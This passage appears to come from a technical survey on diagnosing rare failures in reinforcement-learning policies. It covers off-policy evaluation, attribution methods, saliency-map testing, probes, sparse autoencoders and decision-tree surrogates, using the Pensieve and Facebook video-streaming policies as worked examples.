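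CrystalBox estimates what tends to follow an action, which may differ from anything the policy computes. In the CoinRun experiments, the critic's predictions peaked at a wall that the policy passed through, so a good forecast of the return can be a poor explanation of why the policy acted as it did. If the training traces contain only a few connections like the failed one, the stalling estimate is probably least reliable for the session the engineer needs to diagnose. Comparing the estimate with an actual replay would show how far off it was.

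### When only logs exist

Without a simulator, engineers can't replay a failure, but they can use records of what the current policy did to estimate whether a different policy would have done better. Facebook used this method, called *off-policy evaluation*, to assess notification policies before release. It gives an average for the whole policy, so it can support a diagnosis such as "this policy sends too many messages in this situation" but can't show what would have happened to one customer.

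The simplest version is the importance sampling described earlier, which gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy would take more often. Over a whole episode, the weights for the individual steps multiply:

w = (new probability ÷ old probability at step 1) × (the same at step 2) × …

estimated return = average of w × return over all logged episodes

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the logged action at each of ten steps, the episode gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The estimate may then rest on a few episodes, and adding or removing one can change it substantially. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to compare how often each policy reaches a given state and action instead of multiplying step by step. The weights are still large for anything the old policy rarely did.

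*Doubly robust* methods, which combine a learned model of the reward with a weighted correction for its errors, have the same problem. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) proves that the variance of each correction grows in proportion to 1 divided by the old probability. The correction for an action logged 1 percent of the time has roughly 50 times the variance of the correction for one logged half the time. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes that a learned reward model can also be badly wrong about actions that rarely appear in its training data. This seriously limits the use of these methods for diagnosing rare failures, because the better choice at a critical step is often one that the current policy almost never makes.

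Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, suggest finding the records that an estimate depends on and showing them to an expert. A *transition* is one logged step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Its influence is the change in the estimated return when the analyst removes it:

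influence of j = estimate without j − estimate with all the data

Recomputing the estimate for every transition would take too long, so they derive exact shortcuts for several methods. For ordinary importance sampling, which uses whole episodes, the influence of episode j among N is (estimate − w_j × return_j) ÷ (N − 1). Suppose 10,000 logged notification histories give an estimate of 2.0, and one of them has a weight of 90 and a return of 50. Removing that history would lower the estimate by 0.45, or more than a fifth. Someone should check it before trusting the estimate, because it might belong to a test account.

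Their main experiments use *fitted Q-evaluation*, which repeatedly updates a Q-value for each logged step using the reward plus the current estimate for the action the new policy would take next. They flag any transition that changes the final estimate by more than 5 percent. If no transitions are flagged, the estimate is at least stable. Otherwise, an expert judges whether the flagged transitions are typical. If an influential transition leads to a state where the logs contain nothing similar to the new policy's next action, the data cannot support an evaluation.

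On a cancer simulator, the method's estimates could be compared with the true value. The error was below 1 percent when the method flagged no transitions. It was 38 percent when there was too little data and the method found an influential sequence that led to a dead end. In two other cases, the method flagged transitions for review. The error was 8 percent when those transitions followed the typical course of treatment and 23 percent when they came from unusual patients.

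Gottesman and colleagues then worked with an intensive-care doctor on real records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The method flagged six of 6,863 transitions. One, which changed the estimate by 29 percent, showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was alert and otherwise stable. The doctor judged the drop to be either a measurement error or brief and harmless. When the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal one, the transition lost its influence on the estimate. In another case, the treatment was recorded one step too late, apparently because of a wrong timestamp.

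A streaming or support team could review its logs in the same way, but it should be careful about deleting records, because a real rare failure also looks like an outlier with a large effect on the estimate. If the reviewer removes a real failure as an error, the new policy's estimated return goes up and the evidence of the fault disappears. Before deleting a record, the reviewer needs the surrounding steps and the raw measurements, as the doctor had, and some independent sign that the record is wrong.

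## Tracing a decision to inputs and internal features

Replay can show which decision ruined a session, and a decomposed return can show what rewards the system predicted from it, but neither shows which part of the state led to the choice. *Attribution* methods address this by scoring how much each input, or each feature inside the network, contributed to the decision.

### Gradients and perturbations

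The toy streaming policy from the discussion of verification prefers the top bitrate to the lowest when this score, computed from the network speed v and the seconds of buffered video b, is above zero:

score = max(0, v − 2) − 1.5 × max(0, 4 − b)

Its faulty decision came at v = 6 and b = 2, where the score is 1.

The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Here it is 1 per Mbps of speed and 1.5 per second of buffer, so an engineer who ranked inputs by gradient would wrongly blame the buffer, which was low and counted against the top bitrate. A *perturbation* test, which replaces one input with another value and measures the change, shows that the high speed reading caused the faulty choice. If 3 Mbps and 8 seconds are ordinary values, replacing the speed lowers the score from 1 to −2 and reverses the decision,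 while replacing the buffer level raises the score to 4.

Gradients can also miss an input completely. With 5 seconds in the buffer, the buffer's gradient is zero, although a drop to 2 seconds would lower the score by 3. Perturbation avoids this problem, but its result depends on the replacement value.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied perturbation to agents that play from images. Painting a grey square over part of the screen would add edges that the game never shows, so they blurred a small patch instead, which makes the position of a ball or paddle less certain. They repeated this for patches spaced five pixels apart and scored each one as follows:

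S = ½ × ‖outputs for the original image − outputs for the blurred image‖²

The outputs are the numbers the actor computes just before converting them to action probabilities. If blurring a patch changes two outputs from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.5, the patch scores ½ × (0.64 + 0.25) = 0.445. Plotting the scores over the screen gives a *saliency map*. Because the formula squares the differences, the map shows that a region matters but not which action it makes more likely. A second map, made the same way from the critic's prediction, often highlighted different regions.

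Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a fault they had planted. They trained agents to imitate an expert and added pixels to the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely action. For control agents, those pixels held random values. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps for the first kind highlighted the hint pixels in all three games. Maps also helped diagnose a real fault. They showed that weak agents in Ms. Pac-Man were sensitive to the corridors but not to the ghosts, which led the researchers to check the reward. They found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

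Perturbation-based saliency maps depend on settings like the size of the blur. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) develops a tuning procedure, which was needed to compare methods fairly. It describes its comparison as the first to measure computationally how faithful these maps are to Atari agents.

### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time can miscount when inputs work together. Suppose a policy is choosing between 4.30 and 1.85 Mbps, and its probability of choosing 4.30 depends on what it knows:

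| Known inputs | Probability of 4.30 Mbps |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Speed only | 0.3 |
| Buffer only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Hiding only the speed lowers the probability by 0.3, and hiding only the buffer level lowers it by 0.6. These drops add up to 0.9, but the two inputs together raise the probability by only 0.7.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, fix the total by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could become known. If F is the set of all inputs, C is a subset without input i, and g(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known, then

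φᵢ = Σ over C of [ |C|! × (|F| − |C| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × ( g(C with i added) − g(C) )

With two inputs, both weights are one half. The speed gets ½ × [(0.3 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.6)] = 0.2, and the buffer level gets ½ × [(0.6 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.5. The sum is now 0.7.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that Shapley values are the only way of dividing an action's probability among the inputs that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total change, two inputs with identical effects must get equal scores, and an input that never changes the output must get zero. If a service mixes two policies at random, the scores must mix in the same proportions.

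The conditions do not specify how a policy behaves when an input is unknown. A network needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to choose how to fill in the unknown ones. The *marginal* approach uses values from randomly chosen states, which can create impossible states, such as a small chunk that took a minute to arrive at 5 Mbps. The *conditional* approach averages the policy's behaviour over real states that match the known inputs.

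Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach, but it can give credit to an input the policy never uses. In their example, a vehicle turns right at a sign with a right arrow and "10 miles", then left at one with a left arrow and "2 miles". Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so each gets a score of 0.25 for the turn. Both would get the same scores even if the vehicle's software used only the arrow.

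The choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values matters for the shortcuts described earlier. In Pong, the opponent's paddle closely follows the ball, so conditional values would divide the credit almost equally between the two, even for the decision tree that largely ignored the ball. Marginal values would give the ball almost no credit, so an engineer could see that the tree largely ignored it. For debugging, it makes sense to compute both and investigate any input on which they disagree.

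### Explaining the action, the prediction or the result

An attribution can explain the action the policy took, the return the system predicted or the return that followed. Beechey and colleagues call these behaviour, prediction and outcome. The same feature can have a positive score for one and a negative score for another.

In the three-chunk streaming session from the first section, jumping to 4.30 Mbps instead of staying at 1.85 lowered the return by 12.31. If the probabilities in the table apply to that decision, the buffer reading raised the chance of the jump by 0.5 and so changed the expected return by 0.5 × −12.31, or about −6.2. The same reading may also have raised the critic's prediction. It would then have positive scores for the action and the prediction, but a large negative score for the outcome. An engineer looking for the cause of the freeze needs the action and outcome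 scores.

An input can also determine an action without affecting the return. At the vehicle's first junction, the arrow determines which way the vehicle turns, but both routes to the destination are equally long, so the return is the same either way.

Beechey and colleagues compute outcome scores by hiding inputs from the policy only at the state under study, so the engineer needs a simulator or a good estimate of the return for each action. Applying Shapley values to the critic is easier, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, argues that the resulting scores explain the critic as a predictor and have no meaningful relation to the agent's performance or behaviour.

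### Testing a map by changing the game

A saliency map shows which parts of the input matter to a decision, but people still have to guess why they matter. Greydanus and colleagues found that when the ball approached, their Pong agent's maps highlighted little besides its own paddle, and they concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. That conclusion may be right, but the maps alone could not confirm it.

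Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check the conclusions they draw from saliency maps. In 90 papers they found 46 claims about agents that relied on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such claims themselves. A game could never produce a blurred image, so they used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets a researcher change the game's state and draw the matching screen. They trained agents on two games and made three kinds of map for each changed state.

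The first claim was that agents playing Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, aim at tunnels. It was based on two observations: good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the map highlights that tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less prominent on the left and more prominent on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent recognised tunnels in general.

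The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent may have been using the score to keep track of its route. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the agent's reward to a different degree, usually because the agent died earlier, but the saliency maps stayed nearly the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The score evidently mattered to the agent, but the maps didn't show which changes to it would do harm.

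The third claim, which the researchers formed by watching episodes, was that nearby enemies in Amidar are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlation was close to zero, between −0.06 and 0.04.

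These tests cover one type of agent and two games, and the Breakout test measured how the map changed, not where the agent aimed. Even so, they are good reason to treat a map as a source of hypotheses. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each hypothesis so that an experiment could contradict it, by specifying which things are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results.

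For a streaming failure, the procedure could look like this:

1. Turn the attribution into a prediction, such as "one fast download makes the policy jump to the top bitrate, even after seven slow ones".
2. Change the recorded network speeds in the simulator and let it recompute the state, so that download speeds, download times and buffer levels still agree.
3. Check whether the chosen bitrate changes as predicted.
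4. Make a change of similar size to an input with a low score, which should have little effect.
5. Repeat the test on other failed sessions and on some successful ones.

If one fast download causes the jump in every session, the engineer has found a general behavior of the policy, but if it does so only in the failed sessions, some other part of the state must also contribute.

### Inside a CoinRun agent

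Scores for inputs don't show what the network computes from them. "Understanding RL Vision" (2020) examines in detail the internal features of an agent that plays CoinRun, the platform game from the experiments on goal misgeneralisation. The agent chose each action from a single image, with no memory of earlier ones. Because the coin was the only reward, its critic in effect predicted the chance of finishing the level.

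The researchers concentrated on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the layers that process the image. It contains 32 channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern at every position on the screen. They made it readable in four steps:

1. Calculate how much each channel at each position contributed to the critic's prediction.
2. Do this for a few thousand images, and use a standard compression method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to find a few combinations of channels that account for most of the contributions.
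3. Collect the image patches that activate each combination most strongly and give it a label, such as "coin", "buzzsaw" or "enemy moving left".
4. Colour these features on each frame of an episode, showing whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

For the first step they used *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient while the layer's activations rise from zero to their actual values:

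contribution = activation × average gradient along the way

If an output equals max(0, a − 1) and the activation a is 3, the output is 2. The gradient there is 1, so multiplying it by the activation gives 3, which is more than the output. As a rises from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so it averages two thirds. Multiplying that average by the activation gives a contribution of 2, which equals the output's rise from zero. The contributions across all channels and positions likewise add up to the change in the prediction.

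The researchers used this display to examine some of the rare levels that the agent failed. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was going to land on moved out of view. Lack of memory often contributed to the failures, as did an unlucky random choice of action. The researchers chose these examples by hand and did not rerun the levels with the suspected cause removed.

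They also looked for moments when the result of an action differed sharply from the critic's prediction. At one moment, the predicted chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent because a curved shape in the background activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the agent's own crouching figure activated the buzzsaw feature. Each error lasted one frame and did not affect the agent's behaviour. An engineer could run the same search on any service that keeps its critic.

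To test the labels, the researchers edited the weights. If v is the direction of a feature in the 32 channels, multiplying the next layer's weights by

P = I − v vᵀ ÷ ‖v‖²

removes that direction from what the next layer receives and leaves the rest unchanged. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
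|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The damage was close to what was expected from the labels. This is much stronger evidence than a map, because the failures would have been different if a label had been wrong. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies may have occurred because enemies can turn around.

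When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.2 percent of levels, more often than the edited agent did, so the network must have had ways of detecting them that the labels missed. Repeating the edit never removed more than about half of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws without harming its other abilities. The edits only made the agent worse, so the study left open whether the same technique could correct a failure.

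### Diverse training and readable features

When the researchers retrained the agent on only 100 levels, most of the readable features disappeared. They proposed that readable features tend to appear if and only if the training situations are varied enough at the relevant level of detail. CoinRun randomises where it places objects, and the readable features detected those objects.

To measure this, they trained two agents for each of several level counts, and two researchers rated eight features per agent. The table shows averages over both agents, and the last column is also averaged over both raters.

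| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The ratings were subjective, and the two raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. If it holds, rare failures may be hard to diagnose from features, because a situation that occurs once in 100,000 sessions gives the network little variety to learn from. The network may have no readable feature for it, or no feature at all.

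### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban agent

A decision can also depend on what the policy is about to do next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the failure is visible. The agent had no separate world model, but its network kept a memory of 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board.

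The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving.

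A successful probe shows that the network contains some information, but the policy may not use it. To test whether the policy did, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never step here" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route to the square where it begins. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of levels, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28 to 34 percent with random directions. Interventions to reroute a box worked in 56 to 81 percent of levels, compared with 4 to 32 percent with random directions.

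The researchers avoided saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective, citing Atrey and colleagues. Their own method required them to guess in advance which facts the agent might represent. The network's layout, with one set of numbers per square, made the guess easier to check.

In principle, an engineer could train a similar probe on the hidden layer of a streaming policy, for example to predict whether the buffer will run out within five chunks. If the probe predicted the freezes in failed sessions, the information was available but the policy did not act on it. If the probe missed them, the problem may lie in the inputs or in what the network learned to extract from them. Training the probe would require many recorded freezes.

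### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* search for features without labels. They address a common obstacle to reading a network, which is that one unit often responds to several unrelated things, while a single concept is spread over many units. The autoencoder rewrites a layer's numbers as a combination of many possible features, of which only a few are active at a time. It learns by minimising

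reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. An analyst then looks at the situations that activate each feature and tries to name it.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a small transformer trained with an actor-critic method, the type of method Mao and colleagues used to train Pensieve. The agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules and is told only whether each move was accepted. Its inputs are symbols rather than images, so it is one of the closer comparisons to a service policy. One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that is correct under only one of the rules and succeeded about half the time. This is consistent with a strategy of testing one rule and switching if the move is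 rejected.

The features were less precise as a group. Tan and colleagues selected features that, when active, matched the agent's choice of bucket at least 80 percent of the time. At least one of the selected features was active for every such choice. But when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51 percent of the time, because each feature added its own false alarms. The researchers also did not change any features to see whether the agent's moves would change, so the feature labels remain hypotheses.

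*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for naming features in robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. Its system, MIND, names a feature from a fixed list of concepts and keeps the name only if it still fits in episodes that were not used to choose it. For names that describe a movement, the researchers also hold the feature at a high value and watch how the robot moves. For 12 of 14 movements in one policy, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent.

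MIND also raises an alarm when the features depart from their pattern in successful episodes, and lists the features that contributed most to the alarm. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, with the "about to close" feature active and the "gripper near bowl" feature inactive. MIND would attribute the failure to the policy's decision to close too early rather than to an error in locating the bowl. On one policy, the alarm ranked a failing episode above a successful one 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 98.8 percent for an alarm that used the layer's original activations. The autoencoder therefore helped mainly by explaining failures, although it also halved the false alarms.

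Both alarms need examples of failure to learn from. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) similarly looked for features associated with success and failure in 500 robot runs. A random sample of that size would almost certainly miss a one-in-100,000 fault. The autoencoder may also never learn a feature that would describe only a handful of sessions, because it is trained to minimise average error and such a feature hardly reduces it. The policy's own training has the same weakness. An engineer could add many sessions from a failure search to the training data, but the features would then partly reflect how the search chose those sessions.

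### Directions that flip a decision

*Sensitivity analysis* attributes a decision to its inputs by looking for the smallest change to the state that would have led to a different decision. In the toy streaming policy, the score is 1 at a speed of 6 Mbps and a buffer of 2 seconds. Lowering the speed by 0.31 Mbps and the buffer by 0.46 seconds brings the score to zero, and no shorter step does, so the decision was fairly close. However, the result depends on the units, and measuring the buffer in milliseconds would give a different shortest step.

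Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extends this idea to whole episodes. For each state, the method computes the gradient g of −log(probability of the current best action), which points in the direction that most quickly makes the policy less sure of its choice. It then combines the gradients from n states:

L = (1/n) × Σ g gᵀ

The main direction G is the eigenvector of L with the largest eigenvalue, or the single direction that best matches the gradients overall. To compare the states in one set S with those in another set S′, Korkmaz uses

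Λ = (G′ᵀ L G′) ÷ (Gᵀ L G)

where L and G come from S, and G′ is the main direction for S′. The result is between 0 and 1. Suppose S has two states with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number refers to speed and the second to the buffer. Then L has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and G points along speed. If the policy's decisions in S′ are most sensitive to the buffer, Λ is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25.

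Korkmaz tested the method on four Atari games. Two ordinary sets of episodes gave a Λ of 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong, so an analyst has to measure this normal variation before interpreting a low value. Blurring the screen slightly lowered Λ to 0.27 in Freeway and 0.08 in Pong. The method was also applied to policies that had undergone *adversarial training*, which tries to make a policy robust by exposing it to small harmful changes. These policies still had sensitive directions, but in different parts of the screen. In two of the games, their sensitivity also varied more sharply from one state to the next.

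For a rare failure, the average over a whole episode would mostly describe ordinary states. Computing G for the failed decisions alone and comparing it with G for similar successful ones would be more useful. A good policy should change its bitrate when the buffer gets low, so a sensitive direction is not necessarily a fault. The sensitivity is suspicious when a small change in a measurement, within its normal error, makes the policy jump from the lowest bitrate to the highest.

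### Small networks with named inputs

Most of this evidence comes from games and robots, while many service policies are small networks that read tables or short histories. Inputs to these policies are easier to perturb. An engineer can set the buffer to 8 seconds without deciding how to blur an image, and can test hundreds of values in a moment. Small networks also reduce the need for sparse autoencoders, because an engineer could plot the response of every hidden unit in a network such as Aurora.

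Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for Pensieve's 25 inputs, which have about 34 million subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers ways to estimate them in such cases. It is simpler to group related inputs. Past speeds, past download times, sizes of the next chunk, buffer level, chunks left and last bitrate make six groups, with only 64 subsets. These groups also match how an engineer would describe a fault, since few people would want separate explanations for the fourth and fifth most recent downloads.

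Correlated inputs are a bigger problem in these networks than in most games. Any two of a chunk's size, download speed and download time determine the third, so a policy could rely on any two of them. The conditional approach also needs other logged states with similar values, and a rare state may have hardly any. Changing the network trace and rerunning the simulator avoids both problems, because every state it produces is consistent.

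A list of important inputs may not be enough to explain a decision, as with LIME's lists for Patel and colleagues' two streaming states. In such cases, it is more useful to ask what would have to change for the policy to choose differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, notes that methods for answering this question are under-represented in the field.

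Many of the inputs to large recommenders are learned lists of numbers with no names, so sparse autoencoders and hidden-layer attribution could help more with these policies than with other service policies. However, none of the studies of internal features described here tested a large recommender. The CoinRun researchers listed models with non-visual inputs among their open questions, and Tan and colleagues' sorting game is only a small step towards an answer.

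## Replacing the policy with rules or concepts a person can read

Attribution explains one decision at a time. An engineer who wants to know how a policy behaves in general can train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the policy in a form a person can read. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*:

fidelity = tested states where the surrogate and the policy choose the same action ÷ all tested states

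The surrogate can serve as an explanation while the network keeps making the decisions, or the service can deploy it in the network's place.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Meng and colleagues call their tool Metis. It produced the decision tree for Pensieve, using a method that comes largely from VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018:

1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state with the action the network chose.
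2. Train a tree on these records and let it make the decisions. Where it strays from the network's usual path, let the network take over and record what it does from there. Retrain, and repeat until the tree stays close to that path.
3. Resample the records so that states where a wrong action would be expensive appear more often, then train the tree again.
4. Prune the tree to a size that a person can read.

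The second step matters because a single disagreement with the network, like the odd actions described earlier, can lead to states that don't appear in the network's own sessions. The finished tree agreed with Pensieve on 84.3 percent of decisions, so the two disagreed about seven or eight times in a session of 48 chunks.

In the third step, the probability of drawing a recorded state s with its action a is

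p(s, a) ∝ V(s) − min over a′ of Q(s, a′)

V(s) is the predicted return if the network keeps following its policy, and the second term is the predicted return after the worst available action. The difference is the most that one wrong choice could reduce the predicted return. If V is 20 in an ordinary streaming state and the worst bitrate would lower the return to 18, the weight is 2. In a state with a nearly empty buffer, V is 10 and the top bitrate would lower it to −30, so the weight is 40. If states like this make up 0.1 percent of the records, resampling raises their share to about 2 percent. Pensieve's critic provides V but not the Q-values, so an engineer would have to estimate those separately, for example with a network like CrystalBox's.

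Resampling helps with rare failures only if the system's predictions are right. If the system wrongly predicts a return of 8 after the top bitrate, the weight falls from 40 to 2 and the dangerous state stays at 0.1 percent. The formula therefore tends to give too little weight to failures that happened because the system underestimated a risk. Resampling also cannot add states that are missing from the records.

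Pruning works against rare states too. It looks for the tree with the lowest value of

error rate + α × number of leaves

where a leaf is an end point of the tree and a larger α gives a smaller tree. A branch that handles one record in 1,000 can lower the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it is among the first to go. For typical sessions this hardly matters. Pensieve's tree had up to 1,000 leaves before pruning, and with 200 it came within 0.6 percent of the network's average quality score. Resampling improved the score on 73 percent of network traces, with a median gain of 1.5 percent. The whole extraction took under 40 seconds.

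*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) points out that VIPER needs a network it can keep querying throughout the process. The paper's method instead works from a fixed set of records. It trains a simple policy, such as a linear one, to match the network's action probabilities while favouring actions with a high *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s). The motivating example is a trader whose choice between buying and waiting usually matters little, but who earns most of the profit in a few moments of sharp price movement. Because a simple policy can't copy every decision, it should copy the ones made in those moments.

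The method rests on a guarantee about the average return J. For rewards of at most 1,

J(simple policy) − J(network) ≥ average advantage − γ ÷ (2(1 − γ)³) × D²

where γ is the discount factor and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. At Pensieve's discount of 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000, so the guarantee means very little unless the policies are almost identical everywhere. Because D refers to the worst state, one rare disagreement is enough to spoil it. The training procedure, however, replaces D with squared differences weighted by how often the network visits each state, and a rare state then counts for almost nothing.

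### The bitrates Pensieve hardly ever chose

Meng and colleagues counted Pensieve's choices and found that it rarely picked two of its six bitrates, 1200 and 2850 kbps. Both lie in the middle of the range, and each should be the best choice at some connection speed. By contrast, a policy may have good reason to avoid the highest or lowest bitrate on a given set of connections.

In a follow-up test, Pensieve streamed a 1,000-second video over simulated links with constant speeds between 300 and 4500 kbps. A 3000 kbps link can carry about 2850 kbps of video, so the best policy is to choose 2850 every time. Pensieve chose it for 0.4 percent of chunks and otherwise switched between 1850, which filled the buffer, and 4300, which drained it. Three hand-designed methods settled on 2850.

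Pensieve's reward formula shows why this is a fault. To average 2850 kbps with the other two bitrates, a policy has to use 4300 kbps for about 41 percent of chunks. The viewer gets the same average bitrate, but each jump up and back down subtracts 4.9 points from the reward. Switching therefore reduces the reward by 0.4 points per chunk, out of a possible 2.85, if every stretch at 4300 kbps lasts five chunks, and by 2.0 points if every stretch lasts one.

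On a 1300 kbps link, Pensieve similarly avoided the 1200 kbps bitrate, but this hurt its performance less. It scored 0.983, below the 1.050 of a simple rule based on the buffer level but above RobustMPC's 0.803.

Almost all of this discovery came from counting the policy's actions. Meng and his co-authors acknowledge that an earlier workshop paper had already reported the missing bitrates, and anyone with a log of actions could have found them. Tests on constant-speed links then showed that avoiding these bitrates did harm, and the network's raw outputs showed that it gave the best bitrate a very low probability. The tree reproduced the oscillation but did not explain it. Meng and colleagues suggest that training kept reinforcing the first few bitrates that worked fairly well and abandoned the others, or that it included few similar conditions.

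The tree made the policy easier to repair. Reinforcement learning has no table of correct bitrates to edit, so repairing the network would have meant changing the reward and retraining for hours or days without knowing whether it would help. The tree learns from a table of records, so Meng and colleagues repeated the records containing the missing bitrates until each bitrate made up about 1 percent of the table, then trained the tree again. The new tree scored about 1 percent higher than the original network on average, and 4 percent higher at the 75th percentile on mobile traces. The improvement comes from no longer copying the network exactly, so a service would have to deploy the tree to get the benefit.

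The tree's top two levels split on the bitrate of the last chunk, which counting could not have revealed. Existing methods had not treated this input as the main consideration. Meng and colleagues connected it directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network, which raised average quality by 5.1 percent on the test traces.

The missing bitrates were a common, mild fault. Counting actions exposes such faults because they change the totals, but a bad choice in one session out of 100,000 would leave the totals looking normal.

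### Facebook's linear rule

Facebook went further and put the readable version into service. The streaming network built by Mao and colleagues takes the predicted connection speed, the seconds of video in the buffer and the file size of the next chunk at each bitrate. Plots of its decisions showed boundaries between bitrates that were close to straight lines, so the engineers replaced it as follows:

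1. Pick many random combinations of predicted speed and buffer level.
2. For each, ask the network how likely it is to choose each of several evenly spaced bitrates, and take the average weighted by those probabilities. This is the "intended" bitrate.
3. Find the three numbers a, b and c for which a × speed + b × buffer + c comes closest to the intended bitrates, by least squares.
4. When a viewer is watching, compute the formula and choose the highest available bitrate below the result.

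For example, a rule with invented values could multiply the predicted speed in Mbps by 0.6, add 0.05 for each second of buffer, and subtract 0.2. A predicted speed of 4 Mbps and a 10-second buffer would then give 2.7 Mbps. The player would choose 1.85 Mbps, the highest bitrate on Pensieve's list that doesn't exceed 2.7.

In the week-long trial of more than 30 million sessions, the linear rule delivered 1.6 percent higher bitrates than Facebook's existing hand-designed algorithm, with 0.4 percent fewer stalls. On connections slower than 500 kbps, bitrates were 5.9 percent higher and stalls 2.4 percent fewer. The trial did not include the original network, so the linear rule was compared with it only in simulation. There, the rule lowered video quality by 0.6 percent and, as mentioned earlier, increased stalling by 0.8 percent on average and 8.9 percent at the 95th percentile.

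The simple policies worked well only as copies of more complicated ones. When the engineers trained a linear policy directly, without the neural network, it did no better than the existing algorithm. Meng and colleagues similarly found it hard to train a good decision tree from scratch.

The averaging in the second step can hide a fault. For Pensieve on a 3000 kbps link, it would turn a 59 percent chance of choosing 1850 kbps and a 41 percent chance of choosing 4300 kbps into an intended bitrate of about 2850 kbps. Replacing the network with such a rule might stop the oscillation, but an engineer who used the rule to explain the network would not learn about the oscillation.

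### When the rules are too long or too obscure

A person can easily check three numbers but not a tree with 200 leaves. Trustee, which Jacobs and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on Metis and is designed to balance fidelity, size and stability. It also produces a report meant to show whether the policy has learned a bias.

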